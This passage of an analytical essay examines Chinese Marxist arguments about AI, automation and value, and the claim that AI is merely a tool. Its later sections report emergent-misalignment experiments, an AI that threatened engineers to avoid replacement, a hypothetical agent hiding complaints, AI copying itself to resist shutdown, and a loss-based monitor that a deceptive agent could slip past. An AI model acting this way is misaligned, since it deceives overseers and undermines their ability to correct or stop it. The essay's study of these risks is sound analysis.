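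Wang Shuixing also argues that even if someone built an AI that could do everything people do, firms might not want it, because it might ask for higher wages or start a revolution, and could well develop an anti-human "consciousness". Wang comes close here to the idea of a misaligned agent, but only to suggest that such a system would find no buyers. The example of the early adopter suggests the opposite, since a firm whose rival is making 60 percent with a risky system will feel a lot of pressure to buy one too.

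Wang Shuixing also asks who would buy the goods under full automation, since AI systems are not consumers and unemployed people could not pay. This is a real problem for an economy in which most people live on wages, but it does not show that full automation is impossible, because a government could give people money and firms can sell machines to each other.

The position has not changed much since 2021. Zhu Hongwei (2026), in *"Human-AI Collaboration" and the Transformation of Labor Forms*, says AI is turning from a tool into a "collaborative subject" but still holds that living labor is the only source of value.

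### Factories with almost no workers

The obvious objection to the idea that profit comes from living labor is that a factory can run nearly by itself and still make a good profit.

Many Marxists reply that the labor still exists but is out of sight. Wang Shuixing points out that a so-called unmanned factory may have nobody on the floor, but its control room and research center are full of engineers. Huang Zaisheng (2024), in *Large Model Production and the Contemporary Interpretation of Marx's Labor Theory of Value*, adds "ghost work", the labeling and checking that people do behind apparently automatic services. Larry Liu (2025), in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, mentions the low-paid workers in developing countries who help train OpenAI's models. Yang Tianyu cites workplaces that pay as little as 30 cents for four hours of work.

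This labor is real, and companies have an interest in keeping quiet about it. But the theory holds only if there is enough labor to account for the profit, and a trained model can answer billions of requests, so each answer contains very little of the work that went into training it. The number of engineers needed could also fall. Huang observes that the newest systems are taking over the tasks of knowledge workers. Those tasks include writing the software that, in Wang Shuixing's argument, engineers are needed to write.

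A second reply is that the profit comes from other firms' workers. In the third volume of *Capital*, Marx argued that competition evens out profit rates across industries, so that industries with many machines sell their goods above value and those with many workers sell theirs below it. A highly automated firm can therefore collect surplus value that people produced elsewhere. A monopoly can collect still more, and Yang Tianyu argues that control of platforms, algorithms and data gives digital companies profit rates far above those of ordinary industry. This can explain the profit of one factory, or even of a whole country's technology sector, but not profit in a world where every industry has automated, because there would be no workers elsewhere to produce the surplus value.

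Larry Liu reads Marx differently and concludes that capitalism will never get that far. Workers who lose their jobs to machines compete for the remaining ones, wages fall, and at some point hiring a person costs less than buying a robot. This argument may hold for warehouse robots, but it is weaker for software, because running a copy of a program may cost less than feeding a person.

Huang largely accepts the objection and bases a forecast on it. Huang describes a "black hole" in capitalism that swallows old value and gives out no new value, and predicts that production for exchange will end in economic collapse if machines come close to replacing all living labor. Such forecasts usually rely on the falling rate of profit, which has a serious problem of its own.

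### The Okishio theorem

In 1961 the Japanese Marxist economist Nobuo Okishio published a proof that new technology cannot lower the general rate of profit if real wages stay the same, firms adopt a new method only when it cuts their costs at current prices, and competition evens out profit rates. If the new method affects goods that the rest of the economy depends on, the rate rises.

An economy that produces only grain shows why. Grain serves as seed, feed and wages, and workers earn a third of a sack an hour.

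- With the old method, farmers put in 100 sacks and 300 hours of work, and harvest 300 sacks. Wages are 100 sacks. The farmers spend 200 sacks and gain 100, a profit of 50 percent.
- With the new method, they put in 180 sacks and only 90 hours, and harvest 360 sacks. Wages are 30 sacks. They spend 210 and gain 150, a profit of 71 percent.

Living labor has dropped by more than two thirds, as Marx expected. Measured in labor, the surplus has halved from 150 hours to 75, because it used to be 100 sacks at 1.5 hours each and is now 150 sacks at half an hour each. But the seed and feed have also become cheaper, so the capital has shrunk even faster, from 300 hours to 105. In the annotation example, the profit rate fell to 20 percent because constant capital stayed at 90 while everything else got cheaper. In the grain economy, a method that yielded 20 percent for everyone would also have yielded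 20 percent for the first farmer to try it, who would have kept the old method.

The example also sharpens the objection from automatic factories. If the new method needs no workers at all and turns 180 sacks of grain into 360, the labor value of a sack is zero, and so is surplus value. Yet the farmers end up with twice as much grain as they started with. The Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev made essentially this point in 1898.

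Marxists have answered Okishio in two main ways. The first is that real wages often rise, and if they rise fast enough, profits can fall. But that makes higher wages the cause, which according to Larry Liu was the earlier economist David Ricardo's explanation, whereas Marx blamed mechanization itself. The second is that firms are left with machines they bought at earlier prices. A company that has filled a building with expensive chips may earn a poor return on them if better chips come out a year later. This is probably the better answer for AI, but it makes the fall in profit depend on how fast equipment loses its value. It gives no reason to expect a general collapse just because fewer people work.

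### The "Fragment on Machines"

Marx imagined an almost workerless economy in notebooks he filled in 1857 and 1858, ten years before *Capital*. In the passage, which Italian Marxists later named the "Fragment on Machines", production has become so automatic that the worker steps aside and watches over it. Marx calls machines "organs of the human brain, created by the human hand". The term "general intellect", which Zhang applies to AI, also comes from this passage. Marx wrote the term in English, and *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* (Pasquinelli 2019) quotes an earlier use from an 1824 book by William Thompson, who complained that keeping knowledge from women stunted "the general intellect of the whole community".

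The Fragment also predicts that when wealth comes mainly from science and machinery, labor time will become a poor measure of it, and an economy that exchanges goods according to labor time will break down. People would then measure their wealth in free time. This fits the labor theory better than it may seem to, because Marx distinguishes wealth, meaning useful things, from value. Machines can produce any amount of wealth, but capitalism gets into trouble in the Fragment because it still measures wealth by labor when hardly any labor remains.

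*Artificial Intelligence and the Realization of General Intelligence* (Chen Junkun, 2025) argues that AI is the form Marx's "general intellect" takes today. Chen, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues against the Italian philosopher Paolo Virno, who criticized Marx for locating the general intellect in machines and overlooking that it also exists in living people's imagination, ethical leanings and use of language. Chen replies that machines now reproduce many of these abilities too. Chen concludes that the general intellect comes from people but does not belong to them alone, and that AI might even become a subject separate from humans, though it is too early to say this has happened.

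Wang Shuixing, writing in the same journal, *Studies in Marxism*, would not go nearly that far. Marx's Fragment supports Chen to some extent, since it describes the machine as a virtuoso with a soul of its own. But Marx was writing about steam-driven factories, and he used the image to show that the worker's skill had passed into equipment that capital owned.

Li treats the general intellect mainly as a promise about work. In Li's account, machines will take over routine tasks while people keep invention, difficult decisions and emotional contact, and the standard working week might shrink to between 20 and 30 hours. Li calls this a "civilization of general intellect labor". The promise assumes that machines will not take over creative and emotional tasks, which Chen gives some reason to doubt.

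Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo ask who controls the general intellect. In the factories Marx knew, it was built into machines that capitalists owned. Today much of it consists of data and code, which people can copy and improve together. It could therefore become what Liu and Li call collective intellect, shared by workers and partly independent of capital. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that released parts of its software for anyone to use. They concede that large companies can absorb such software, because those companies still have the data, computing power and customers. Cheng Meng (2026), a philosopher at Wuhan University, proposes public ownership as the way to free the general intellect from this conflict.

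### A revival of Marxist economics?

The economist Yanis Varoufakis, a former finance minister of Greece, believes AI has made such ideas respectable again among Chinese economists. In *China's AI boom is reviving Marxist economics* (2026), he recalls a professor at a leading Chinese department admitting two years earlier that most colleagues paid "only lip service to Marxism". Since then, the minority who took Marx seriously have found new arguments.

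According to Varoufakis, Chinese Marxists argue that American companies build AI services to rent them out and siphon off surplus value from the industries that still make things. Chinese companies, in this account, put AI into factories and give the software away, so even small manufacturers can automate cheaply. These Marxists argue that if the labor needed falls toward zero in every industry at once, goods become so plentiful that value itself disappears. They say a capitalist economy could not survive that, but China could, because its state can accept falling profits and pass the gains on as cheap goods.

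The evidence for a revival is thin. Varoufakis, who holds a research post at Fudan, relies on conversations with economists he does not name and gives no figures on appointments, courses or publications. State funding for Marxist research was also growing well before the AI boom, so it is hard to tell how much AI has added. The argument may be popular in Beijing simply because it makes Chinese industrial policy look good. Varoufakis himself ends by asking whether the state would really use the machines to give people free time or would produce a new elite that lives off them.

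### Does public ownership turn lost jobs into free time?

In the grain economy, the new method needs 90 hours of work instead of 300. The farmers could dismiss 70 percent of the workers and gain 150 sacks. They could also keep everyone, cut everyone's hours by 70 percent and still pay the old wage of 100 sacks. They would then gain 80 sacks, 20 fewer than before the change. A private farmer with competitors is unlikely to choose the second option. A public owner could choose it, which is the strongest point in favor of the Chinese argument. But a public owner could also take the 150 sacks and build more farms, so the argument is incomplete without a reason for the state to choose free time over growth.

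Liu Haijun, of Tianjin Normal University, argues that losing a job does harm mainly because it means losing an income, and that private ownership creates this link. Under public ownership, Liu argues, the time saved would belong to everyone. Liu also expects private property to lose its purpose, because it depends on scarcity, while AI makes goods abundant and scientific knowledge does not run out when people share it. Knowledge can be shared this way, but AI also needs chips, electricity and land, which are still scarce. As a practical arrangement, Liu borrows a proposal to manage collective property through a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that no single party controls. The ledger could record who owns a factory, but people would still have to decide its working hours.

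None of the figures in the article bear on this decision. The consulting firm Accenture expected AI to raise labor productivity in 12 rich economies by up to 40 percent by 2035. Researchers at Oxford examined 702 occupations and put 47 percent of American jobs at risk. By one Chinese estimate, AI will affect about 77 percent of China's workforce within 20 years. These forecasts vary widely, but they suggest that machines could save a great deal of labor. The Chinese state already owns much of the country's industry, but Liu Haijun gives no example of a Chinese enterprise that automated and then shortened its workers' hours without cutting their pay.

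Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo name two mechanisms. One is "people-centered" policy, by which they mean AI education, new ways for people and machines to work together, and supervision of the algorithms that manage workers. The other is the "new whole-nation system", in which the state directs money and talent toward technologies it considers vital. Their main example is a national project that sends data from China's crowded east to computing centers in the west, which they regard as a way of keeping core technology out of private hands. The project may well do that, but a working data network does not guarantee shorter hours for the people who work on it, and Liu and Li give no figures on hours or incomes.

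Wang Shuixing treats the coronavirus pandemic as a worldwide "social experiment" that confirmed the advantages of using technology under socialism. But countries differed in wealth, age structure and policy as well as ownership, so the comparison cannot show that public ownership was the cause. It also isn't direct evidence about working time.

Yang Tianyu has the most concrete plan. State-owned companies would automate and earn more, and the state would pay the returns to all citizens as a basic income. Part of the money would supplement social insurance for people in irregular work. If unemployment still rose, the Party could order every firm, public or private, to shorten the working day. Yang contrasts this with a French proposal to cut the working week from 39 hours to 33 and wages by 5 percent, which was supposed to create two million jobs. According to Yang, the proposal was never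 carried out because it would have reduced surplus value too much.

Some evidence supports the first half of the plan. Yang reports that nearly half of the spending in China's state capital budget already goes to the general budget for social security and livelihoods. He also cites work by the French economist Thomas Piketty and others linking China's large public wealth to a slower rise in inequality than in the United States. But Yang does not say how much each person would get, and part of a budget could come to very little per person when divided among 1.4 billion people.

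The second half is weaker. Yang writes that working hours fell during earlier industrial revolutions because workers fought for it, not because owners acted out of conscience. In the Chinese plan, an order from the Party replaces that struggle. The Party certainly has the power to give such an order, but Yang gives no example of automation leading it to do so, and does not explain what would make it act if shorter hours slowed growth.

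Liu Haijun expects public ownership to also remove the danger to human survival. Liu argues that once capital uses AI for profit, the probability that the technology gets out of control "tends to infinity", presumably meaning that it becomes nearly certain, because competing owners will ignore the interests of workers, of society and even of their own class. This is a quite convincing explanation of why companies might release unsafe systems. Liu also claims that AI can threaten humanity only under private ownership, since a robot has no interests of its own and only people can have conflicting interests. But competing states can neglect safety too, and a badly trained system can do damage without having any interests.

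## The argument that AI is a tool and cannot rule people

Chinese Marxists answer the fear that AI will one day rule people by arguing that AI is a tool and that tools do not rule anyone. In their view, people who seem to suffer under AI are suffering under other people. Liu Haijun's remark that a robot has no interests of its own is part of this argument. Yuan Wei, of the School of Marxism at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, made the fullest philosophical case for it in 2021. *Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans*, a more authoritative essay, appeared in *Qiushi* on July 15, 2026 under the name Wen Ping, a pen name for commentaries.

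The complete argument has five steps.

1. AI is objectified human ability.
2. Only beings capable of social practice are subjects.
3. Only subjects can rule.
4. Where AI seems to rule, some people are therefore ruling others, or people have given up their own judgment.
5. The remedy therefore lies in institutions.

Neither text contains all five, and a reader has to supply what is missing.

| Step | Yuan | *Qiushi* essay |
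|---|---|---|
| AI is objectified human ability | States it and argues for it | States it, with an appeal to Marx |
| Only beings capable of practice are subjects | States it in substance | Does not discuss practice, but treats people as the only subjects |
| Only subjects can rule | Assumes it | Does not state it |
| Apparent rule by AI is rule by people, or surrender | Rule by the owners of capital | Mostly surrender to algorithms |
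| The remedy is institutional | Replace capitalism with socialism | Laws, ethics review, company liability, public education |

Yuan's argument depends most on its third step, which he never defends. After arguing that AI cannot engage in practice, he calls it obvious that such a machine will not rule people.

### Why Yuan thinks AI cannot practice

In Marxist philosophy, practice is the purposeful activity through which people change the world and themselves. Yuan thinks practice makes people human, and he agrees with Engels that labor played the decisive part in human evolution. In his view, anyone who fears rule by AI tacitly assumes that AI is a more capable kind of person. He therefore argues that AI lacks what practice requires and so is not a person.

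- Purpose: Marx wrote that the worst architect is better than the best bee, because the architect has built the cell in his head before building it in wax. AI has no such plan and only carries out instructions. Yuan foresees the reply that modern systems learn. He answers that learning is also a way of carrying out instructions, since the algorithm fixed from the start how the system would learn and within what range.
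- Creativity: because AI cannot leave that range, it cannot invent anything.
- Awareness: the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 without knowing that it was playing Go.
- Needs: even an animal wants food and drink. AI wants nothing, so it has no standard of its own by which to shape the world.
- Growth: people come to understand the things they work on and develop as a result. AI, according to Yuan, only processes particular inputs in particular settings.

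Yuan's claim about purpose is true in one sense, but in that sense it proves little. A learning algorithm determines how a system adjusts to its data, but developers still have to test the system to find out what it has learned. Biology also limits how and what people can learn, and that does not mean people have no purposes.

The claim about creativity now looks weakest. Wang Yaqi, who also teaches at a school of Marxism, cites a fibrosis drug from Insilico Medicine. AI picked the biological target and designed the molecule, and the drug had reached phase 2 clinical trials. Yang Qingfeng, the Fudan philosopher who regards superintelligence as a new kind of agent, describes RT-2, a Google DeepMind robot model that could choose a nearby object to use as an improvised hammer. Yuan could reply that both results still fall within the range of the algorithm, but if that range includes designing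 new drugs and improvising tools, it puts little limit on what AI can create.

Yuan's argument about awareness relies on the "Chinese room" thought experiment of the American philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows an English rulebook to choose which characters to send out in reply to those he receives. To people outside, his answers look like a native speaker's, although he understands neither the questions nor the answers. The thought experiment may well show that a program can lack understanding, but it cannot show that the program lacks ability, because Searle stipulates that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. If the man's replies were payment orders to a bank, the money would move whether or not he could read them.

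AlphaGo raises the same difficulty. Yuan is probably right that the program did not know it was playing, but Lee still lost.

### Two meanings of "rule"

The third step depends on what it means to rule. In a demanding sense, a ruler issues commands, wants people to obey and recognizes those people as subordinates. More or less by definition, only a subject in the philosophical sense can do that, so a flood does not rule the town it destroys. In a looser sense, something rules people if it determines what happens to them against their will and they cannot stop it.

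The third step is true in the demanding sense, but the conclusion is then not very reassuring, since people could lose control of an AI system without being ruled by it. The looser sense would make the conclusion very reassuring, but the third step would then need an argument that Yuan does not give. Much of the persuasive force of the word "tool" comes from switching between the two senses.

The AI agent that hides suppliers' complaints can do harm without being conscious, as long as its behavior persists and it has enough access. Engineers can test for both conditions without settling whether the agent is a subject.

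The best reply on Yuan's behalf is that the goal belongs to whoever built the system. AlphaGo tends toward winning because DeepMind wanted it to win. This is true of AlphaGo and most software, and the reply would hold for AI in general if somebody had chosen every tendency that AI systems have. That is an empirical question, and researchers have now run experiments on it.

### The finding on emergent misalignment

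In February 2025 Betley and colleagues, from the research group Truthful AI, University College London and other institutions, reported an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it, training the finished model further on a narrow set of examples, in this case computer code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's summary of the version that *Nature* published in January 2026, the original model seldom wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80 percent of the time.

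That was the aim of the training. The researchers then asked the model selected questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the original model. Its philosophical reflections included the claim that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes answered other questions with harmful or violent advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. They found it in several models, including one from the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, but could not explain how the bad behavior spreads from one task to another.

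Other researchers have since extended the result. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that Turner and colleagues produced the effect with light fine-tuning on medical, financial and extreme-sports data. Soligo and colleagues found similar patterns of internal activity in models that had become misaligned separately, and could use these patterns to suppress the misbehavior across models. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), they also argue that it is easier to make a model misaligned in general than on only one task.

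Others have found the effect less uniform. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment varies considerably from question to question. The model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted how well aligned an answer would be afterward. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more skeptical. It reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on seemingly minor features of the training data. A few good examples at first appeared to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of the apparent improvement came from differences in response length. Once the experimenters evened out the lengths, the models could go back and forth between good and bad behavior.

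These results count against Yuan's claim that people set the limits of what AI does. Betley and colleagues deliberately chose insecure code, but they did not choose the remarks about enslaving humanity. The sensitivity to response length makes it less likely that the models had acquired a stable hidden aim, but it does little to support Yuan's claim. If developers can change a model's behavior by accident, through the length of its answers, they have less control over it than he supposes.

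The model in this experiment did much less than the complaint-hiding agent. It gave an answer about enslaving people but did not try to enslave anyone, and the study did not test whether it would look for another way when someone blocked it. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue, who open their article on "reverse value alignment" with this experiment, also cite a 2025 report by the AI company Anthropic, in which an AI system threatened engineers to avoid being replaced. Such a case would be closer to what safety researchers fear, although a threat in a test does not show that nobody can stop the system.

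A Marxist could answer that the malice came from people, since the model had learned from human writing, which contains many villains, and training on insecure code led it to act like one. Something like this may be true. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* notes that the original researchers pointed vaguely to a "malicious persona" in the model. But this would only explain where the behavior comes from. For the fourth step to hold, somebody must be ruling through the machine or must have surrendered to it, and neither was true of the researchers, who were surprised by its answers.

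### "Cannot" and "should not"

Wen Ping, writing in *Qiushi*, is less certain than Yuan that AI cannot come to dominate humans. In Wen Ping's account of Marx, the machine "should not be alienated into a force that dominates humans", which treats domination as a possibility to be prevented. The essay's title demands that AI forever remain a tool, a demand that would be unnecessary if AI could not become anything else. Wen Ping also wants to let technology "return to its place as a tool", which implies that it has already begun to leave that place.

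Wen Ping worries most that people will stop judging for themselves. They begin to describe their own growth in terms of "parameters" and see other people as user profiles. The "deeper danger" comes when AI decides who gets information, resources and opportunities, and ordinary people can neither understand nor question its decisions. They then become data points for the technology rather than its masters. Yuan would ask who owns the algorithms, but Wen Ping's essay never mentions capital. Wen Ping blames an exaggerated faith in algorithms and traces it to the Industrial Revolution and "Western instrumental rationalism". As a corrective, Wen Ping turns to the Chinese classics, above all the distinction between the Way and the implement in the *Book of Changes* and Confucius's saying that a gentleman is not a vessel.

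The more authoritative of the two texts makes the more cautious claim. An official who followed it could support research on AI systems that resist correction without contradicting it. But the official would not get the idea from the essay, because every problem it describes comes from people deferring to AI or abusing it.

People often do surrender decisions to AI. A loan officer who approves whatever the software recommends can go back to reading the files, but this is harder if the bank has dismissed everyone who knew how to read them. Deference also makes other failures worse. The more a company trusts the agent that pays its bills, the longer it will take to discover the hidden complaints. Surrender can therefore lead to loss of control, and a single case may involve both.

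The two texts also differ on the remedy. Yuan wants to replace the capitalist mode of production. Under capitalism, he expects mass unemployment, a rich elite that upgrades itself with implants and gene editing, and wars fought with intelligent weapons. He thinks such a war is the real danger behind physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end humanity. So he accepts that AI may destroy people, but only if other people use it to do so. Under socialism, he expects only minor risks, such as individuals using AI against each other, and calls them controllable and fairly easy to remove. He concludes that China has already resolved the major risks at the root.

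Yuan does not explain how changing a trained system's owner would change what it does. Betley and colleagues found the same effect in American and Chinese models. This does not refute Yuan, because Alibaba Cloud, which developed the Chinese models, is a private company that competes in a market. But it does mean he needs to show that public ownership would make the difference.

Five years later, Wen Ping gives no such assurance, warning that without guidance and constraint, "technology for good" can only remain a slogan. Wen Ping calls for clear rules on data collection, algorithmic decisions and model evaluation, and for ethics review from research to use, so that AI stays traceable, explainable and accountable. Wen Ping also wants companies to answer for the harm they do and the public to learn how algorithms work. Most of these measures would also help against a misaligned agent, if evaluators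 look for one. But a law requiring explanations works only if someone can give them. If engineers do not know why a model behaves as it does, the law depends on technical research that the essay does not mention.

In *Historical Materialist Reflections on the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, Lan Yang grants that AI may come to have "cognitive, reasoning, and thinking abilities similar to humans". But Lan calls it simulated intelligence, without life experience or the capacity for practice, and declares humanity "fully capable" of leading its development. The conclusion doesn't follow, because something can lack these qualities and still be hard to steer, as a virus can. Lan also wants China to strengthen its ability to control AI and to use laws and standards to clarify the boundary between the human subject and the AI tool, which would be unnecessary if the nature of AI already guaranteed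 that boundary.

### Capital as an "automatic subject"

Marx described capital as a process that has no mind but still dominates people. In the first volume of *Capital*, he describes how an owner spends money on machines, materials and labor, sells the resulting goods for more money, and starts again. He calls the value that grows as it passes through these forms an "automatic subject". The owner's personal wishes hardly matter, because a manufacturer who tires of expanding and lets the machines grow old will lose customers to competitors who keep investing. Even the people who profit from the process have to obey it, although nobody designed it and no single person can stop it.

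This is awkward for the tool argument. If capital is a subject, then something can be a subject without engaging in practice in Yuan's sense, and the second step fails. If Marx was speaking figuratively, then something that is not a subject dominates both workers and owners, and the third step fails.

A Marxist can reasonably reply that capital is a relation between people and consists entirely of what they do, so its power over them is still a human power, though no individual directs it. This reply saves the fourth step, but it requires Yuan to accept that people can collectively produce a power that serves a tendency none of them chose and none can correct alone. If he accepts this about markets, he can hardly rule it out for AI on the ground that AI has no purposes.

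The comparison between capital and AI also has limits. Capital acts only through people and would stop if every owner and worker stopped on the same day. An AI agent depends on people for electricity and repairs, but it may carry out a thousand steps before anyone checks what it has done. Marx's account of a process that escapes its makers fits the race between AI companies quite well, and it shows that domination does not require a mind. But it does not explain how a particular trained system might evade its operators.

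Lan comes close to using this vocabulary by quoting Marx and Engels on how our own product becomes "an objective power above us, eluding our control", and applying the words to technology. The passage comes from *The German Ideology*, where this power is people's own social activity under the division of labor, not a machine. Lan accepts that technology can elude control in this way, but only under private property.

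Wang Yaqi starts from the same tradition but reaches a different conclusion. Marx wrote that the machine has a soul of its own, and Wang Yaqi adds that capital gives it that soul. Capital rules workers through the machines they appear to serve. In her view, removing capital would make the relation simple again, with the worker as the subject and the machine as the means. So far, her reasoning matches the fourth step of the tool argument.

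She then says that AI is too different from the machinery Marx described for anyone to derive its features directly from his account. She writes that people's main worry today, ahead of losing their jobs, is that AI as a whole may escape human control and turn against them. She traces this worry to the opaque way in which AI systems learn and to the new knowledge they may produce on their own. She also considers it urgent to turn value alignment from an abstract principle into engineering standards that people can test and apply, and cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that misaligned systems could disempower or even exterminate humanity. She finds talk of silicon life replacing carbon life exaggerated, and she still trusts socialist institutions to deal with the problem. But she accepts that there is an engineering problem to deal with, which Yuan's argument was supposed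 to rule out.

### Who controls "uncontrollable" AI

Marxists can also challenge the fear of uncontrollable AI by asking whom it benefits, as Cugurullo (2026) does in *The Obscure Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. Cugurullo is a geographer at Trinity College Dublin, and a doctoral student at Qufu Normal University's school of Marxism translated his article for a Chinese university journal. He calls the idea that AI is escaping human control a myth that credits machines with human traits and an autonomy they lack. In his view, a few powerful parties control how AI is made and spread, and they make these decisions undemocratically. He therefore sees aligning AI with human values as primarily a matter of letting citizens take part in the decisions, including decisions to stop a technology before anyone develops it.

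Much of this argument is right. Companies decide whether to train a model, release it and connect it to other systems, and an executive who speaks of AI as a force of nature is avoiding responsibility for those decisions. Wang Yaqi quotes a similar observation, that the people who claim to fear AI most are also the most determined to build it and enjoy the wealth it brings.

But control over whether a system exists is different from control over what it does. A company's board may have complete power to release an AI agent but no reliable way to stop it from hiding complaints. In that case a few people control AI in Cugurullo's sense, but nobody controls it in the sense that concerns safety researchers. The two criticisms strengthen each other, since a small group that answers to no one is more likely to release a system it does not understand.

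Cugurullo's criterion can also be used against Chinese officials. He objects to a few people making decisions without the public, and that objection applies to a ministry as much as to a company in California. Yuan asks who owns AI and could answer that in China the people do, through the state. That answer would not meet Cugurullo's objection, because public ownership does not guarantee that the public takes part in decisions.

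### Chinese philosophers who reject the tool view

The tool view is common in China, but scholars do not have to hold it. A leading Chinese journal published Yang Qingfeng's critique of it. Sun Kaiqi works in the student affairs department of the Party committee at Southeast University in Nanjing. One of the grants that funded his article with Wang Jue is for research on student culture from the perspective of Xi Jinping's cultural thought.

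Yang Qingfeng first objects to the view that AI is a tool that steadily improves from narrow AI to general AI to superintelligence. Yang compares the real development to a rock with cracks that have not yet split it. The first crack is technological, between a tool and an agent. The second is philosophical, because a superintelligence would be a subject with knowledge of its own. The third concerns existence, because people would have to live with a being unlike any before it.

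He also thinks supporters of the tool view confuse what ought to be with what is, because they treat the ethical demand that AI should assist people as a description of AI. The criticism fits Yuan and Lan's statement that humanity is fully capable of leading.

Yang Qingfeng's clearest example is switching a machine off. Someone who throws away an old kettle owes it no explanation and gets no reaction, but a superintelligence might freeze in something like fear, copy itself elsewhere, or talk people out of their decision. Yang suggests that the best outcome would be an AI that takes people as its highest end and shuts itself down, as a person might make a sacrifice, but he does not explain how to build one.

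He calls his article philosophical speculation about future possibilities and does not claim to prove that superintelligence will arrive. His speculation sometimes goes beyond the evidence, as when he moves quickly from RT-2's choice of a makeshift hammer to the possibility of machine consciousness. The robot's success shows only that it could do the task. He even suggests that people may have no choice but to trust a superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God, which is strange advice given his earlier description of how such a system might resist being switched off.

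In July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues presented a longer treatment, a Fudan University report on risk and ethics in the age of superintelligence. Their listed advisers include a member of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, though the institute itself may not agree with them. The group calls the tool view short-sighted and to some extent harmful, because it leads people to overlook dangers that ordinary tools don't have. Their term "spherical" risk draws on the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who describes human life as taking place in shared "spheres". It means a danger that grows inside a relationship between a person and an AI system, so no one can list it in advance and assign it a probability.

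Their main case is Jonathan Gavalas, an American who became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 and died by suicide two months later. His father has sued Google. The group holds that Gavalas's conversations with Gemini gradually changed how he thought and felt, and describes the chatbot as an algorithm with neither consciousness nor responsibility.

That description matters more than the group seems to notice. Elsewhere the group defines superintelligence by first-person experience and self-awareness, and Yang Qingfeng's article likewise connects the danger with AI becoming a subject. Like Yuan, they assume that the danger depends on whether AI can be a subject. Yuan expects no rule by AI because he thinks it cannot be one, while they expect a new kind of danger because they think it may become one. If they are right about the Gavalas case, a system that is not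 a subject can already do grave harm through its effect on a person over time. Whether AI will ever have experiences would then be less urgent than either side supposes.

The group's remedy is a "contract" between people and AI. A monitoring program compares the AI system with a reference model. For each piece of text, it measures how badly each of the two predicted what came next (the "loss") and adds up the differences:

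*D* = Σ (loss of the system − loss of the reference model)

When *D* passes a threshold, the system must stop and refer the matter to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the first five differences are 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The sum is 1.3 after four differences and 2.2 after five, so the system stops at the fifth. A second program flags commands that contradict each other, such as saving a life and respecting a locked door, so that the system does not try to resolve the conflict by itself.

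Stopping and asking is sensible, but the group's signal for when to do so is doubtful. *D* measures how poorly a system predicts its situation, so it may catch an honest system in an unfamiliar situation. But an agent that hides complaints every day is in a familiar situation and may not trigger the monitor. The group aims for the monitor to catch at least 90 percent of conflicts but reports no trial of the system.

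They also contradict themselves about who makes the final decision. The committee is supposed to leave it to people, but a later chapter gives a superintelligence the same vote as any human when the contract is revised. The group argues that without equality the contract would be only a command, which people would be too weak to enforce. But if people are too weak to enforce a command, they are also too weak to enforce a contract, and the group does not show why a superintelligence would keep one.

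Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue also criticize the tool view for treating technology as neutral until someone uses it. They argue that AI already carries the values and prejudices of its designers and its training data, so engineers who overlook this add a second set of values to a system that already has one. They also describe how AI can influence its users. To get good results from a chatbot, people learn to phrase their requests as it requires, and they gradually start to think of themselves as machines. They come to value what can be calculated and neglect the rest. People remain nominally in charge but follow standards set by AI, much as Hegel's master ends up depending on the slave.

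Sun and Wang call the last stage "colonization", but they add that AI need not start it, because people bring it about in their eagerness to master the technology. Although they begin by rejecting the tool view, Wen Ping, an official defender of that view, warns of much the same surrender. Only Sun and Wang's first stage, in which AI deceives its trainers about its values, requires anything that Wen Ping leaves out.

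Their most practical proposal is to limit how long every AI system runs, what it can do, how much computing power and data it uses, and how far its influence reaches. For the time limit, they suggest a function that gradually reduces a system's performance until it stops working. Yuan could accept all of this as sound engineering, because none of it depends on treating AI as a subject. But the limits would hold only as long as the system could not copy itself or change its own settings, so someone would still have to test for behavior that is impossible according to the tool argument.

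Sun and Wang concede that AI is at present only a "quasi-subject" and that its equality with people exists only as an idea. They still want to include it in the chain of legal and social responsibility, as a member of society that people can supervise and even punish. They hope this will close the gap in responsibility when no human seems to be at fault. Cugurullo's objection applies fully here, because if the law can blame the agent for the missing complaints, the company that released it is less accountable.

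## "People-centered": which people, and who speaks for them

Chinese officials can answer Cugurullo's complaint that a few powerful parties control AI by saying that China's AI policy is "people-centered". That English phrase translates two Chinese ones. *Yi ren wei ben*, "taking people as the root", uses *ren*, which can mean one human being or many. *Yi renmin wei zhongxin*, "centered on the people", uses *renmin*, the people as a political body, as in "People's Republic". The difference matters because an individual may have a complaint against the state even though, in Party theory, the *renmin* already rule through it.

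### Hu Jintao's phrase and Xi Jinping's

Hu Jintao led the Party from 2002 to 2012. His leadership put forward the phrase *yi ren wei ben* at a Central Committee meeting in October 2003 as the core of its "scientific outlook on development", according to Liu Lijuan's 2012 comparison of the phrase with older Chinese thought. According to Fewsmith's *Promoting the Scientific Development Concept*, the policy responded to officials' pursuit of growth in gross domestic product, which encouraged false figures and dubious construction projects while the people left behind in the interior went without help. English writers already called the new approach "people-centered", though China Daily's *People first policies* (2007) used "people first".

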